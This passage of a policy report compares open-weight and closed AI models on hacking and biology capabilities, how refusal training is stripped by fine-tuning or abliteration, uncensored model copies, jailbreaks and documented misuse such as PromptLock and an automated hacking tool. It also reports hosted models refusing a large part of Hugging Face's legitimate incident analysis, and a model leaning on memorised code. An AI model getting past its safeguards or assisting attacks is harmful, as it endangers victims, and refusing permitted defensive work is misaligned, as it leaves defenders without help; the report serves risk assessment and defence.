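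A model's general capability is only loosely linked to its ability to build exploits. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is among the best open-weight models in general but did poorly at building full exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation, or training on another model's outputs, as a possible reason. A model distilled from a hosted flagship that refuses to write exploits would see few examples of them. This hypothesis would explain how a model can come close to the flagships on general tests and still lack one of their most dangerous skills.

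Much of biology depends more than programming does on specialised facts, such as how a particular organism behaves or why a procedure tends to fail, and small models store fewer of them. This is also why filtering dangerous biology out of the training data is a plausible defence, while filtering out programming would ruin the model. A computer can check within seconds whether an exploit works, so a developer can automatically reward a model over thousands of attempts, whereas checking a laboratory procedure takes people, equipment and often days.

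Hacking also draws on memory, so the division isn't strict. Irregular, which tests AI models for security risks, asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source software. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. In some runs, the memorised code only confirmed what the model had already found. Still, a smaller model would probably remember less of that code, and might find fewer flaws even if it reasoned equally well.

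### AISI's comparison of open and closed models

In July 2026, AISI published its first public estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and looked for closed models that performed about as well.

One set of tests had 70 narrow tasks in areas such as finding vulnerabilities, cryptography and working out what a program does without its source code. AISI grades each task by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 require roughly one to three years' experience, 19 require three to ten years, and eight require more than that. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and AISI compared the average success rates.

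At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

AISI also ran the models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with vulnerabilities built in. In the one it describes in most detail, "The Last Ones", the model starts with a foothold in a company network of about 20 machines and has to complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

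GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and was not at the frontier of hacking ability. On this test, DeepSeek therefore lagged the frontier by more than the four to seven months AISI reports overall.

The open models were much cheaper in both the narrow tasks and the simulated attacks. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek V4-Pro more than 40 times for the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5, which matters because an attack often needs to work only once.

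The simulated networks are easier to attack than many real ones. They have no human defenders or defensive software, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI treats its results from them as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan. But AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them.

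In April, AISI had also seen some of the largest jumps in hacking ability in its tests, from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It warned that its results did not predict whether open models would make similar jumps.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it initial access and told it to.

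On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. But Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, on any of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the best closed models did so on about 20. The estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is less certain than those for other models because it rests on this one benchmark. At the end of July, open-weight models could carry out much of a network attack but seemed unable to build the strongest exploits.

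### GLM-5.3 and the Firefox fixes

In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). Mythos Preview, the closed model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in April, succeeded in 56. On Anthropic's own set of 100 harder tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 solved none. *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored zero on Anthropic's exploit test.

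Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in stressing the dangers of open weights, but other evidence supports the main finding. Z.ai's own ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3, 54.4%, is close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. Irregular ran 13 attack scenarios based partly on real incidents, and GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. But comparing scores from different testers requires care. Mythos Preview built complete exploits in about 14% of Anthropic's attempts, while the best closed models in the British and American test did so on about half of the vulnerabilities, so either the models or the test conditions must have differed substantially.

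In October 2026, Epoch AI reported a test closer to a real attack. Mozilla publishes the source code of its Firefox browser, including security fixes that have not yet reached users. Anyone who reads a fix can try to infer the flaw it repairs, which remains in every user's browser until the update arrives. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 such fixes, and the model produced working exploits for six Firefox releases at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. These were "one-click" exploits, which require only one click from the victim.

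Closed models could already build working exploits. Anthropic had found that Mythos Preview built eight from 18 recent Firefox fixes without human help, and eight more from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. The two studies' success rates can't be compared because Epoch AI's headline result counts only successes. GLM-5.3 changed who can try to build exploits. A criminal group can afford $1,000 per exploit, and with a downloaded model it needs no account that a provider could close.

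### Why estimates of the lag differ

Epoch AI also has a version of its capabilities index for hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that GLM-5.3 scores highest among open-weight models on it, matching the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Lyptus Research measures how long a hacking task, in human working time, a model can complete. It estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

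| Source | Open models | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 narrow tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | More than 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking index | 6–7 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Open models generally | Length of hacking tasks | 5.7 months |

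AISI's July figure of four months and Epoch AI's October figure of six to seven do not show that the gap grew over the summer, because the two institutes tested different models on different tasks. AISI's own results for one model range from four months to nearly seven. The choice of skill can matter even more. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reports that GLM-5.2 roughly matched Mythos Preview at spotting vulnerabilities about two months after Mythos Preview appeared, yet CAISI gave GLM-5.2 well under half of Mythos Preview's score for exploiting them.

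The starting date may also explain some of the difference. AISI compares release dates, whereas Epoch AI's general estimate also counts the months after an open model's release. If its hacking index works the same way, the estimate includes the two months between the release of GLM-5.3's weights and mid-October, when Epoch AI published the estimate. Mythos Preview appeared roughly six to seven months before publication, so counting back from the release of GLM-5.3's weights instead would give a gap of less than five months.

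Uneven progress at the frontier also makes the lag between open and closed models harder to interpret. According to jc-aiwiki, which summarises an Epoch AI analysis from June, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploit development. An open model that matched it within five months was behind it by release date but still ahead of the trend for closed models. A single lag figure does not show this, and a difference of a few months probably means little.

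The amount of computation a tester allows also affects scores. Lyptus Research found that raising GPT-5.3-Codex's limit from two million to ten million tokens increased the length of tasks it could complete from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, measured by how long they take a person. AISI's comparisons seem fairly robust to this, because the open models matched the same closed ones when AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks.

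### Biology

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the safety organisation SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on hacking and biology and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 in both. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, including those on dual-use biology, knowledge that can serve both medicine and weapons. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it, so the hacking comparison with that model must be incomplete.

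In CAISI's test, GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers tried publicly known jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks with no stated malicious purpose. SaferAI's benchmark tasks may have been more like these, which could explain the apparent difference between its refusal results and CAISI's. On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 complied more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so this result measures willingness to help, not ability.

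Even correct answers might not enable someone to do the work. Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They gave 153 novices a series of laboratory procedures relevant to work with viruses. Some could use language models and the others had only the internet. About four people with models (5.2%) completed the series, compared with about five without (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. With so few people finishing, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The group with models did slightly better on most of the individual procedures.

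The trial used models from mid-2025, and the best downloadable models have since passed them. CAISI rates GLM-5.2's overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. No published trial has repeated the experiment with 2026 models, so the result offers some reassurance about what novices could do with mid-2025 models, but much less about what they could do with GLM-5.2. The trial also doesn't show how much a model would help a trained biologist, who already has the practical skills the novices lacked.

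### Models small enough for a personal computer

GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 have roughly 750 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. These three models are 25 to 100 times as large as Muse Glimmer or Gemma 4 31B, and their developers, unlike Meta and Google, don't keep a more capable flagship closed. Their results show what open-weight models can do, but are poor evidence about Western developers' smaller open models.

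*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the smallest model with a notable result, GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 320 billion parameters. Given public information about two flaws, one recently disclosed in Chrome, the model built a working exploit that combined them. Kumari writes that this took eight hours of the model's time and 20 minutes of human attention, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. At 4 bits per weight, the model would need about 160 GB of memory, which is too much for any gaming card but feasible on a well-equipped workstation.

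Models of about 40 billion parameters or fewer seem to have had no comparable independent test of their hacking or biology capabilities. AISI, CAISI and SaferAI have not published results for Muse Glimmer, Gemma 4 31B or Qwen 3.8 27B. OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as it could before release, but the larger gpt-oss model has 117 billion parameters. Nobody appears to have measured how far a 30-billion-parameter model would get in "The Last Ones", how many ExploitBench milestones it would reach, or how much it would help a novice in a laboratory.

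Qwen 3.8 27B came within a point of GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index, but it may not get as far in a simulated attack. A strong general model can be weak at hacking (Kimi K3, for example, failed to complete a single exploit), and a small model remembers less code and may make more errors over a long task. Extra training could narrow any gap, as it did between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and anyone who downloads the weights can attempt it. Compression may weaken a model only slightly. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 at 8 bits per weight instead of 16 and still reproduced Z.ai's scores on two benchmarks, though the 4-bit versions that people run at home lose more capability.

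In biology, the trial by Hong and colleagues may be more informative about small models than about large ones. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B and Gemma 4 31B score close to the best closed models of spring 2025 on the ECI, and those are about the same generation as the models in the trial. If the trial's models gave novices little help, a small open model with a similar score should not give much more, and it would probably know fewer of the relevant facts. This is indirect evidence at best, because two models with the same overall score can differ widely in one subject. Someone could also connect the small model to a search engine or a collection of scientific papers, which would supply some of the facts it lacks.

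### What the lag gives defenders

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. While only closed models have a given hacking ability, their developers can offer it to people who defend software and withhold it from others. The defenders can then find and fix vulnerabilities before anyone can download a model that finds them.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave access to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. One release of Firefox contained fixes for 271 of them, and Willison (2026) quotes Bobby Holley, the browser's chief technology officer, as saying that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening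 Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both the models and better techniques for directing them, so access explains only part of the result.

The total for Glasswing may overstate what the model added. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of its analysis, Epoch AI could not determine how much of the jump in reported vulnerabilities came from a better model and how much from a surge in spending on the search. The head start was short in either case. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August and planned to publish its weights about two weeks later, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

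After a flaw is found, someone has to write a fix, test it and get it to users, and the Firefox study shows that publishing the fix can help an attacker. Z.ai says that its search of 269 open-source projects found 2,436 vulnerabilities, of which only 53 were public when it launched GLM-5.3, with thousands of findings still under embargo while it notified the projects. Five months is useful for a browser that updates itself, but a hospital device that its manufacturer updates once a year will still be vulnerable when attackers get the model.

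Defenders outside programmes like Glasswing don't get the head start. For a volunteer maintaining a small open-source project, the release of an open model may be the first chance to use these capabilities, and Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too. Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers this overstated, because criminals can change their tactics in a week and hospitals can't adapt that quickly. Delangue's argument is strongest for software that many organisations share and update centrally, while Papadatos's applies more to organisations that are slow to install updates.

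Several things could shorten the lag. Z.ai more than doubled its ExploitBench score in two months without training a new base model, so another developer with a strong base model could presumably do something similar. Developers could also distill a closed flagship, which would help if its answers included exploits. A company could also publish its former flagship when a successor arrives, as Meta did with Muse Spark Open. The lag would then depend on how often the company replaces its flagship. Because open models are cheap to run, attackers can also make up for some of a model's weakness by paying for more attempts.

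Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that restricting closed models gains little time. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had just urged organisations to prepare, which Uren took to mean that they no longer expected to keep advanced hacking abilities out of malicious hands. The programmer jyn, in *a year to fix security*, wants defenders to spend whatever time remains finding flaws, fixing them and getting the fixes installed. Smaller models should lag for longer, which gives defenders more time before attacks using these abilities run on an ordinary laptop, but that lag offers no protection from attackers who can afford to rent a larger machine.

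## How safeguards are lost after release, and the misuse seen so far

Anyone who has an open model's weights can cheaply remove its refusals and keep most of its ability. Public websites already host thousands of modified copies, and programmers have built openly malicious tools on them. There is much less evidence of serious harm, partly because running a model on one's own computer leaves few records. Some of the best-documented misuse involves closed models.

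### Why refusal training does not last

A model gains most of its knowledge in pre-training. Refusal training comes later and takes far less time. It makes the model likely to refuse certain requests but does not delete the knowledge needed to answer them. Deleting that knowledge would be difficult because the same facts often have legitimate uses. For example, a model that can explain which medicines are dangerous together also has some knowledge of poisons.

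Refusal training often changes only the first few tokens of a response, according to research cited in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026). A model continues from what it has already written, so a response that opens with an apology tends to become a refusal, and one that opens by agreeing tends to go on to answer. Refusal training makes the apology likely, but anyone who has the weights can reverse that with further training.

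Researchers have also linked refusals to identifiable patterns in a model's internal activity (*RefusalGuard*, 2026). Suppressing those patterns, a technique called abliteration, can stop a model from refusing without further training.

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on as few as ten harmful examples could make a model comply with more than 90% of the harmful requests in a test, while it kept its general language ability, according to *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026). One of the models that lost its safeguards was OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is closed. A company that sells fine-tuning of a hosted model therefore faces the same problem, but it can screen the customer's examples, close the account and delete the fine-tuned model.

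### How much ability survives

In *TamperBench* (2026), Hossain, Kowal and colleagues tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters. They scored the harmfulness of the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how compliant, specific and convincing the answers were. They counted only tampered models that kept at least 90% of their original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Under the most effective attack, every model scored above 0.74 for harmfulness, including five that other researchers had hardened against tampering. Early tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results.

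These results are worst cases, because the researchers searched for the most damaging version of each attack. A less patient attacker would often be less successful. But once one person succeeds, they can publish the modified model for everyone else to use.

The limit on lost ability matters because a damaged model can look more dangerous than it is. A confident but wrong answer can still get a high harmfulness score for being specific and convincing. When Hossain and colleagues relaxed the limit from 10% to 20%, harmfulness scores rose further. With no limit, some models complied readily but may have lost the ability to give useful help.

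The modified copies that people publish also comply with unsafe requests far more often than the originals. In Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), unmodified models complied with fewer than one in five unsafe requests, such as those for election disinformation or help with crimes. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), citing the preprint of the same study, gives a rate of 74.1% for uncensored models.

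### Losing safeguards by accident

A developer can weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. Fine-tuning on harmless examples adjusts some of the same weights that refusal training adjusted, and the new examples don't reward the model for continuing to refuse. Merging, which combines the weights of two or more models, can weaken refusals if one of those models doesn't refuse. Compression rounds every weight, which may erase some of the small changes that refusal training made.

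The effect of fine-tuning varies widely. According to *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024), the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B produced toxic text in 7.8% of tests, and Meta's post-trained version in 4.1%. Further fine-tuning by the researchers raised the rate to 7.3%, and a Chinese-language version that people were downloading about 41,000 times a month reached 5.5%. But another community version scored 4.0%, slightly lower than Meta's. With the older Llama 2 7B, the researchers' version also scored lower than Meta's, at 5.8% compared with 6.3%. Toxic text is mostly insults and hatred, so these figures don't measure how readily the models would help with a crime.

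A model can also stop refusing without becoming harmful. For example, a model asked how to get into a locked car might suggest calling a locksmith. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) measures both compliance and harmful answers in models fine-tuned on ordinary instructions, and finds that compliance is generally more common. A test that counts only refusals will therefore overstate the loss of safety.

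Companies can easily miss damage to a model's safeguards. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections while its performance on tasks stays the same. A company that adapts a model to summarise contracts will check its summaries, but may never test how it responds to dangerous requests. The company may also have started from a copy that someone else had already altered. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend using cryptographic signatures to confirm that a file is the one its developer published, because testing a model's behaviour can't establish where it came from.

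### Model size, and the difference between willingness and skill

A larger model's refusals do not seem harder to remove, but removing them exposes more dangerous capability. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) stripped the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. They measured the "safety gap", which is how much a model's dangerous capability in biology, chemistry and hacking increases when its safeguards are removed, and found that it grew with model size. A very small model has little dangerous knowledge to offer even if it complies with every request.

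A 30-billion-parameter model such as Muse Glimmer is well within the range these researchers studied, so there is little reason to expect its refusals to be more durable. The evidence is weaker for the largest open models. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* notes that most research of this kind compares only two to five sizes or mixes model families, and that much of it stops at 70 billion parameters.

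Removing a model's refusals makes it more willing to help but doesn't give it new knowledge. If a small model never stored a rare fact about a pathogen, an uncensored copy won't have it either, and may invent an answer. Adding a harmful skill, by contrast, requires examples that teach the skill, people who can tell good results from bad ones, and often a lot of computing power. Z.ai used further training to more than double GLM-5.2's score for building exploits, but it is an AI company with its own researchers and hardware. OpenAI tested both kinds of change on gpt-oss before releasing it.

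Most people who misuse open models seem to rely on abilities the models already have. The malicious applications that 10a Labs examined are mostly conventional programs built around existing uncensored models. Their makers added instructions, software tools and an interface but did not modify the models further.

### Uncensored copies in public repositories

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and found 3,471 originals whose makers had deliberately removed their safeguards. It also found 8,164 compressed copies of such models, about 2.4 for each original. CBS News quotes Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, as saying "every open-weight model has an abliterated version of it".

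Removing refusals used to require some knowledge of how language models work. In November 2025 a free program automated the job, and the number of new original modified models rose from about 89 a month to about 338. Small models are the most popular to modify, and those with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which run easily on laptops and consumer graphics cards, make up 41% of all entries. Among modified models of Western origin whose base model 10a Labs could identify, 52% come from Meta's Llama family and 17% from Google's Gemma.

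Taking down an original has little effect once other people have copied it. One account that had published 936 compressed copies later disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies of its models survived elsewhere. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed versions, so acting against a few large redistributors would affect supply more than acting against the thousand or so people who make originals.

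A modified model is not in itself evidence of harm. Some people remove refusals so that the model will write adult fiction or answer reasonable questions about medicine or security that the original declines. 10a Labs searched GitHub, a website for sharing code, and found 1,643 applications built with modified models. It classified 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that depends on the lack of safeguards. The other 75% could serve good or bad purposes.

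These numbers are approximate because 10a Labs used a language model to classify everything, and no person checked a sample for errors. The applications had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark) in total, or an average of about seven each. Many of them probably have few users, though stars may undercount them because people who download tools such as malware generators may avoid bookmarking them.

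Download counts, on the other hand, can overstate the demand for uncensored models. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, identified 11,598 such models on Hugging Face. One of them, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had more than 19 million downloads, but it is an ordinary base model to which Mistral had never added moderation. Lin and colleagues count it because it can produce harmful text, but most people who downloaded it were presumably not looking for that.

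Some models in public repositories also endanger the people who download them. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned nearly 3.3 million public repositories and found five malicious models. The main campaign hid a program that lets an attacker control a Windows computer remotely. The five models had 2,428 downloads in total, but the number of victims could be much lower because a download doesn't prove that the malware ran.

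### Sexual abuse and abusive imagery

Lin and colleagues traced 52 web applications to uncensored models. The applications' services included help with hacking and malicious code, and erotic role-play, some of which involved the sexual abuse of children. One application reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. Open weights probably made these businesses easier to sustain, because the provider of a hosted model could close their accounts at any time.

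The evidence about images is weaker. Muse Glimmer accepts images as input but produces only text, so abusive imagery generally comes from separate image models. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Models, Open Risks* that most research on bypassing image models' safeguards uses a few standard models in a laboratory, which reveals little about the many variants people share. The American public radio station WYSU (2026) reports that several users of the social network X said they had made pornography with abliterated models. These claims don't show how common abusive images are, or how many people would have made them with a hosted service.

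### Fraud and hacking

Fraud often requires less ability than hacking, because even a fairly weak model can write a plausible email from a bank. The main advantage of an open model is that no provider can ban the sender. But criminals have also used closed models. *Malla* (2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers as *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, examined the language models behind criminal services. Two of OpenAI's hosted models, Davinci-002 and Davinci-003, produced better phishing messages and malicious code than the two uncensored open-weight models in the comparison, so a criminal with access to a closed model had good reason to choose it at that time.

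Attackers can also use other people's models without paying for them. The security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service and captured the full instructions of an automated hacking tool. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026), the instructions directed the model to find targets, break into them, steal data and install software that mines cryptocurrency. The tool could continue for up to 100,000 steps without human approval.

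The tool looked for open models that their owners had left exposed to the internet and for ways into companies' paid accounts with commercial providers. In both cases someone else paid for the computing, and the operators avoided an account ban. They also included a jailbreak for models that might refuse. Open weights helped them mainly by adding poorly protected servers to the list of targets. Symantec's decoy received more than 127,000 outside requests, but most only probed for models, keys or configuration files, so the total is not a count of attacks.

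### PromptLock

In August 2025 the security company ESET announced the discovery of PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment). PromptLock sent fixed prompts to gpt-oss-20b, a model OpenAI had released that same month, and the model wrote small programs to list the victim's files, inspect them, copy selected data and encrypt it (ESET, 2025). Ordinary malware contains its harmful code from the start.

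PromptLock turned out to be a research prototype. Md Raz, a doctoral candidate at New York University, and his colleagues built it to show that a language model could carry out a complete ransomware attack, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. ESET had found samples on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for analysis, but had not seen the program used in a real attack.

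The case still shows what a small open model can add to an attack. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the malware can contact a copy of gpt-oss-20b on a server the attacker controls, so it doesn't have to install the model on the victim's computer. If it used a model hosted by a provider, the provider could spot the repeated prompts and cut it off. ESET identified the model only as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, so the researchers who built the malware may not have needed an uncensored copy. Many steps in a ransomware attack, such as listing or encrypting files, look harmless on their own.

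Google later observed criminals carrying out real attacks with malware that calls language models, according to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*. Attackers have therefore adopted the idea, but they may not have needed open weights to do so. Around the time of ESET's announcement, Infosecurity Magazine reported that a criminal had used Claude, a closed model, to develop and distribute ransomware.

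Safeguards on hosted models fail regularly. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 7% of the time. More recently, the research organisation Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web. A host can patch such weaknesses, so an attacker using a hosted model may have to keep finding new jailbreaks. An attacker using an open model has to remove its refusals only once, or can download a copy from someone who already has.

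### Why the record is incomplete

If the Claude users whom Anthropic banned over possible biological weapons work had run Gemma on a laptop instead, Google would have had nothing to report. Investigators might learn of such use if they seized the laptop or the user talked about it, but most private use would never come to light. According to a summary by IISD, a policy research institute, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also concludes that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace.

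The number of published cases is weak evidence of which kind of model criminals prefer, because it also depends on how often misuse is caught. Suppose 100 criminals use a closed, hosted model and another 100 use an open one. If the provider catches 30 of the first group and the police catch one of the second, the public record will contain 30 cases of closed-model misuse and one of open-model misuse, even though both are equally common.

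Because records are missing, some of the evidence of misuse is weak. WYSU reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy a building in the United States. The person may have been boasting, and even if the claim was true, the model's answers may have been wrong or available through a search engine. The claim shows interest in using such models but doesn't show that open weights made an attack more feasible.

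Symantec saw the hacking tool only because its operators sent their instructions to a decoy. A more careful group running GLM-5.3 on its own machines would not make that mistake, and its victims might notice the break-in but not be able to tell which model had helped. No major attack using a small open model has been confirmed, which is mildly reassuring, but that could also be the case if a few had gone unnoticed.

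### How Hugging Face used an open model for defence

The best-documented defensive use of an open-weight model is Hugging Face's investigation of the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents. The attackers had left a log of more than 17,000 events, and the company wanted language models to reconstruct the attack from it, which meant giving them large amounts of real attack code. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus and Fable "refused a large part of that work". According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face had already begun containing and reconstructing the attack with open models when the two companies made contact.

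Open weights mattered here because Hugging Face had no time to negotiate an exception to the hosted models' filters. By running the model itself, Hugging Face also kept the attackers' data, including the stolen credentials, inside the company. A hosted account with fewer restrictions would have avoided the filters, but the data would still have left the company.

Hugging Face recommends that defenders choose a capable model they can run themselves and test it before they need it, though it says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Following this advice is easier for Hugging Face than for most organisations, because GLM-5.2 is far too large for an ordinary computer. Under the company's post, one reader asked whether Qwen 3.6 27B would be enough for a victim with less hardware. Another replied that GLM-5.2 would run on four "sparks", presumably NVIDIA's small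 desktop AI computers. This seems feasible, because the model would take about 380 GB at 4 bits per weight and four of those machines have 512 GB of memory in total, but it would probably run much slower than on Hugging Face's servers.

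## Testing the worst case before release

Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as possible. The fine-tuned model was about as capable in biology as o3, a closed model OpenAI was already selling, and worse at hacking. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, ran a fine-tuning study on its own open model, Inkling, in 2026. Meta instead based two of its three risk ratings for Muse Glimmer on the model being weaker than Muse Spark. That inference can be sound only if the stronger model would be safe without its safeguards.

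### Why refusal tests are not enough

Developers have often judged how dangerous an open model is by the share of harmful requests it refuses. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) cite the reports on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 as examples. They object that such tests cover only the published version, which a determined attacker will alter.

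Refusal tests also give similar scores to models that differ greatly in how easily people can misuse them. On StrongREJECT, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, the nine open and closed models in Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) all score between 98.0% and 99.8%. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 98.6% and Claude Fable 5 scores 98.7%, but only DeepSeek's users can remove the refusals from the weights. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra says her team found removing refusals "pretty trivial and low-cost" with the open-weight models it tested.

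Refusals can also hide what a model is able to do, because a model that refuses to answer scores the same as one that doesn't know the answer. Gryphon Free Response is a set of long-answer questions about creating biological threats, on which human experts score about 20%. The published gpt-oss scores roughly zero because it always refuses, but after OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning it beat the experts.

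### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but had technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect data on harmful subjects, and a seven-figure dollar budget for GPU time. To estimate the most this attacker could achieve, they used OpenAI's own training system, which is probably better than what most attackers have.

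The budget is large compared with the cost of training the model. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, the 2.1 million GPU-hours that OpenAI spent on training gpt-oss-120b would cost about $4 million. The attacker is therefore limited mainly by expertise and data, and the study tests the model against a well-funded organisation.

The researchers rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests to make it more compliant. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, while it kept its scores on general benchmarks such as the science test GPQA. They also used further reinforcement learning to add skill in biology and hacking. They described the training only in general terms and did not release the resulting weights. They left out AI self-improvement, the third risk OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was far from a dangerous level and a little extra training seemed unlikely to change that.

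OpenAI tested whether the fine-tuned model would reach "High" capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities. In biology, High means that a model could give novices meaningful help creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so o3 was the main reference point. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 that does not refuse. They treated it as an upper estimate of what someone could get from the hosted model by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. In the hacking tests, o3 refused only 0.7% of the time, so they used the ordinary version.

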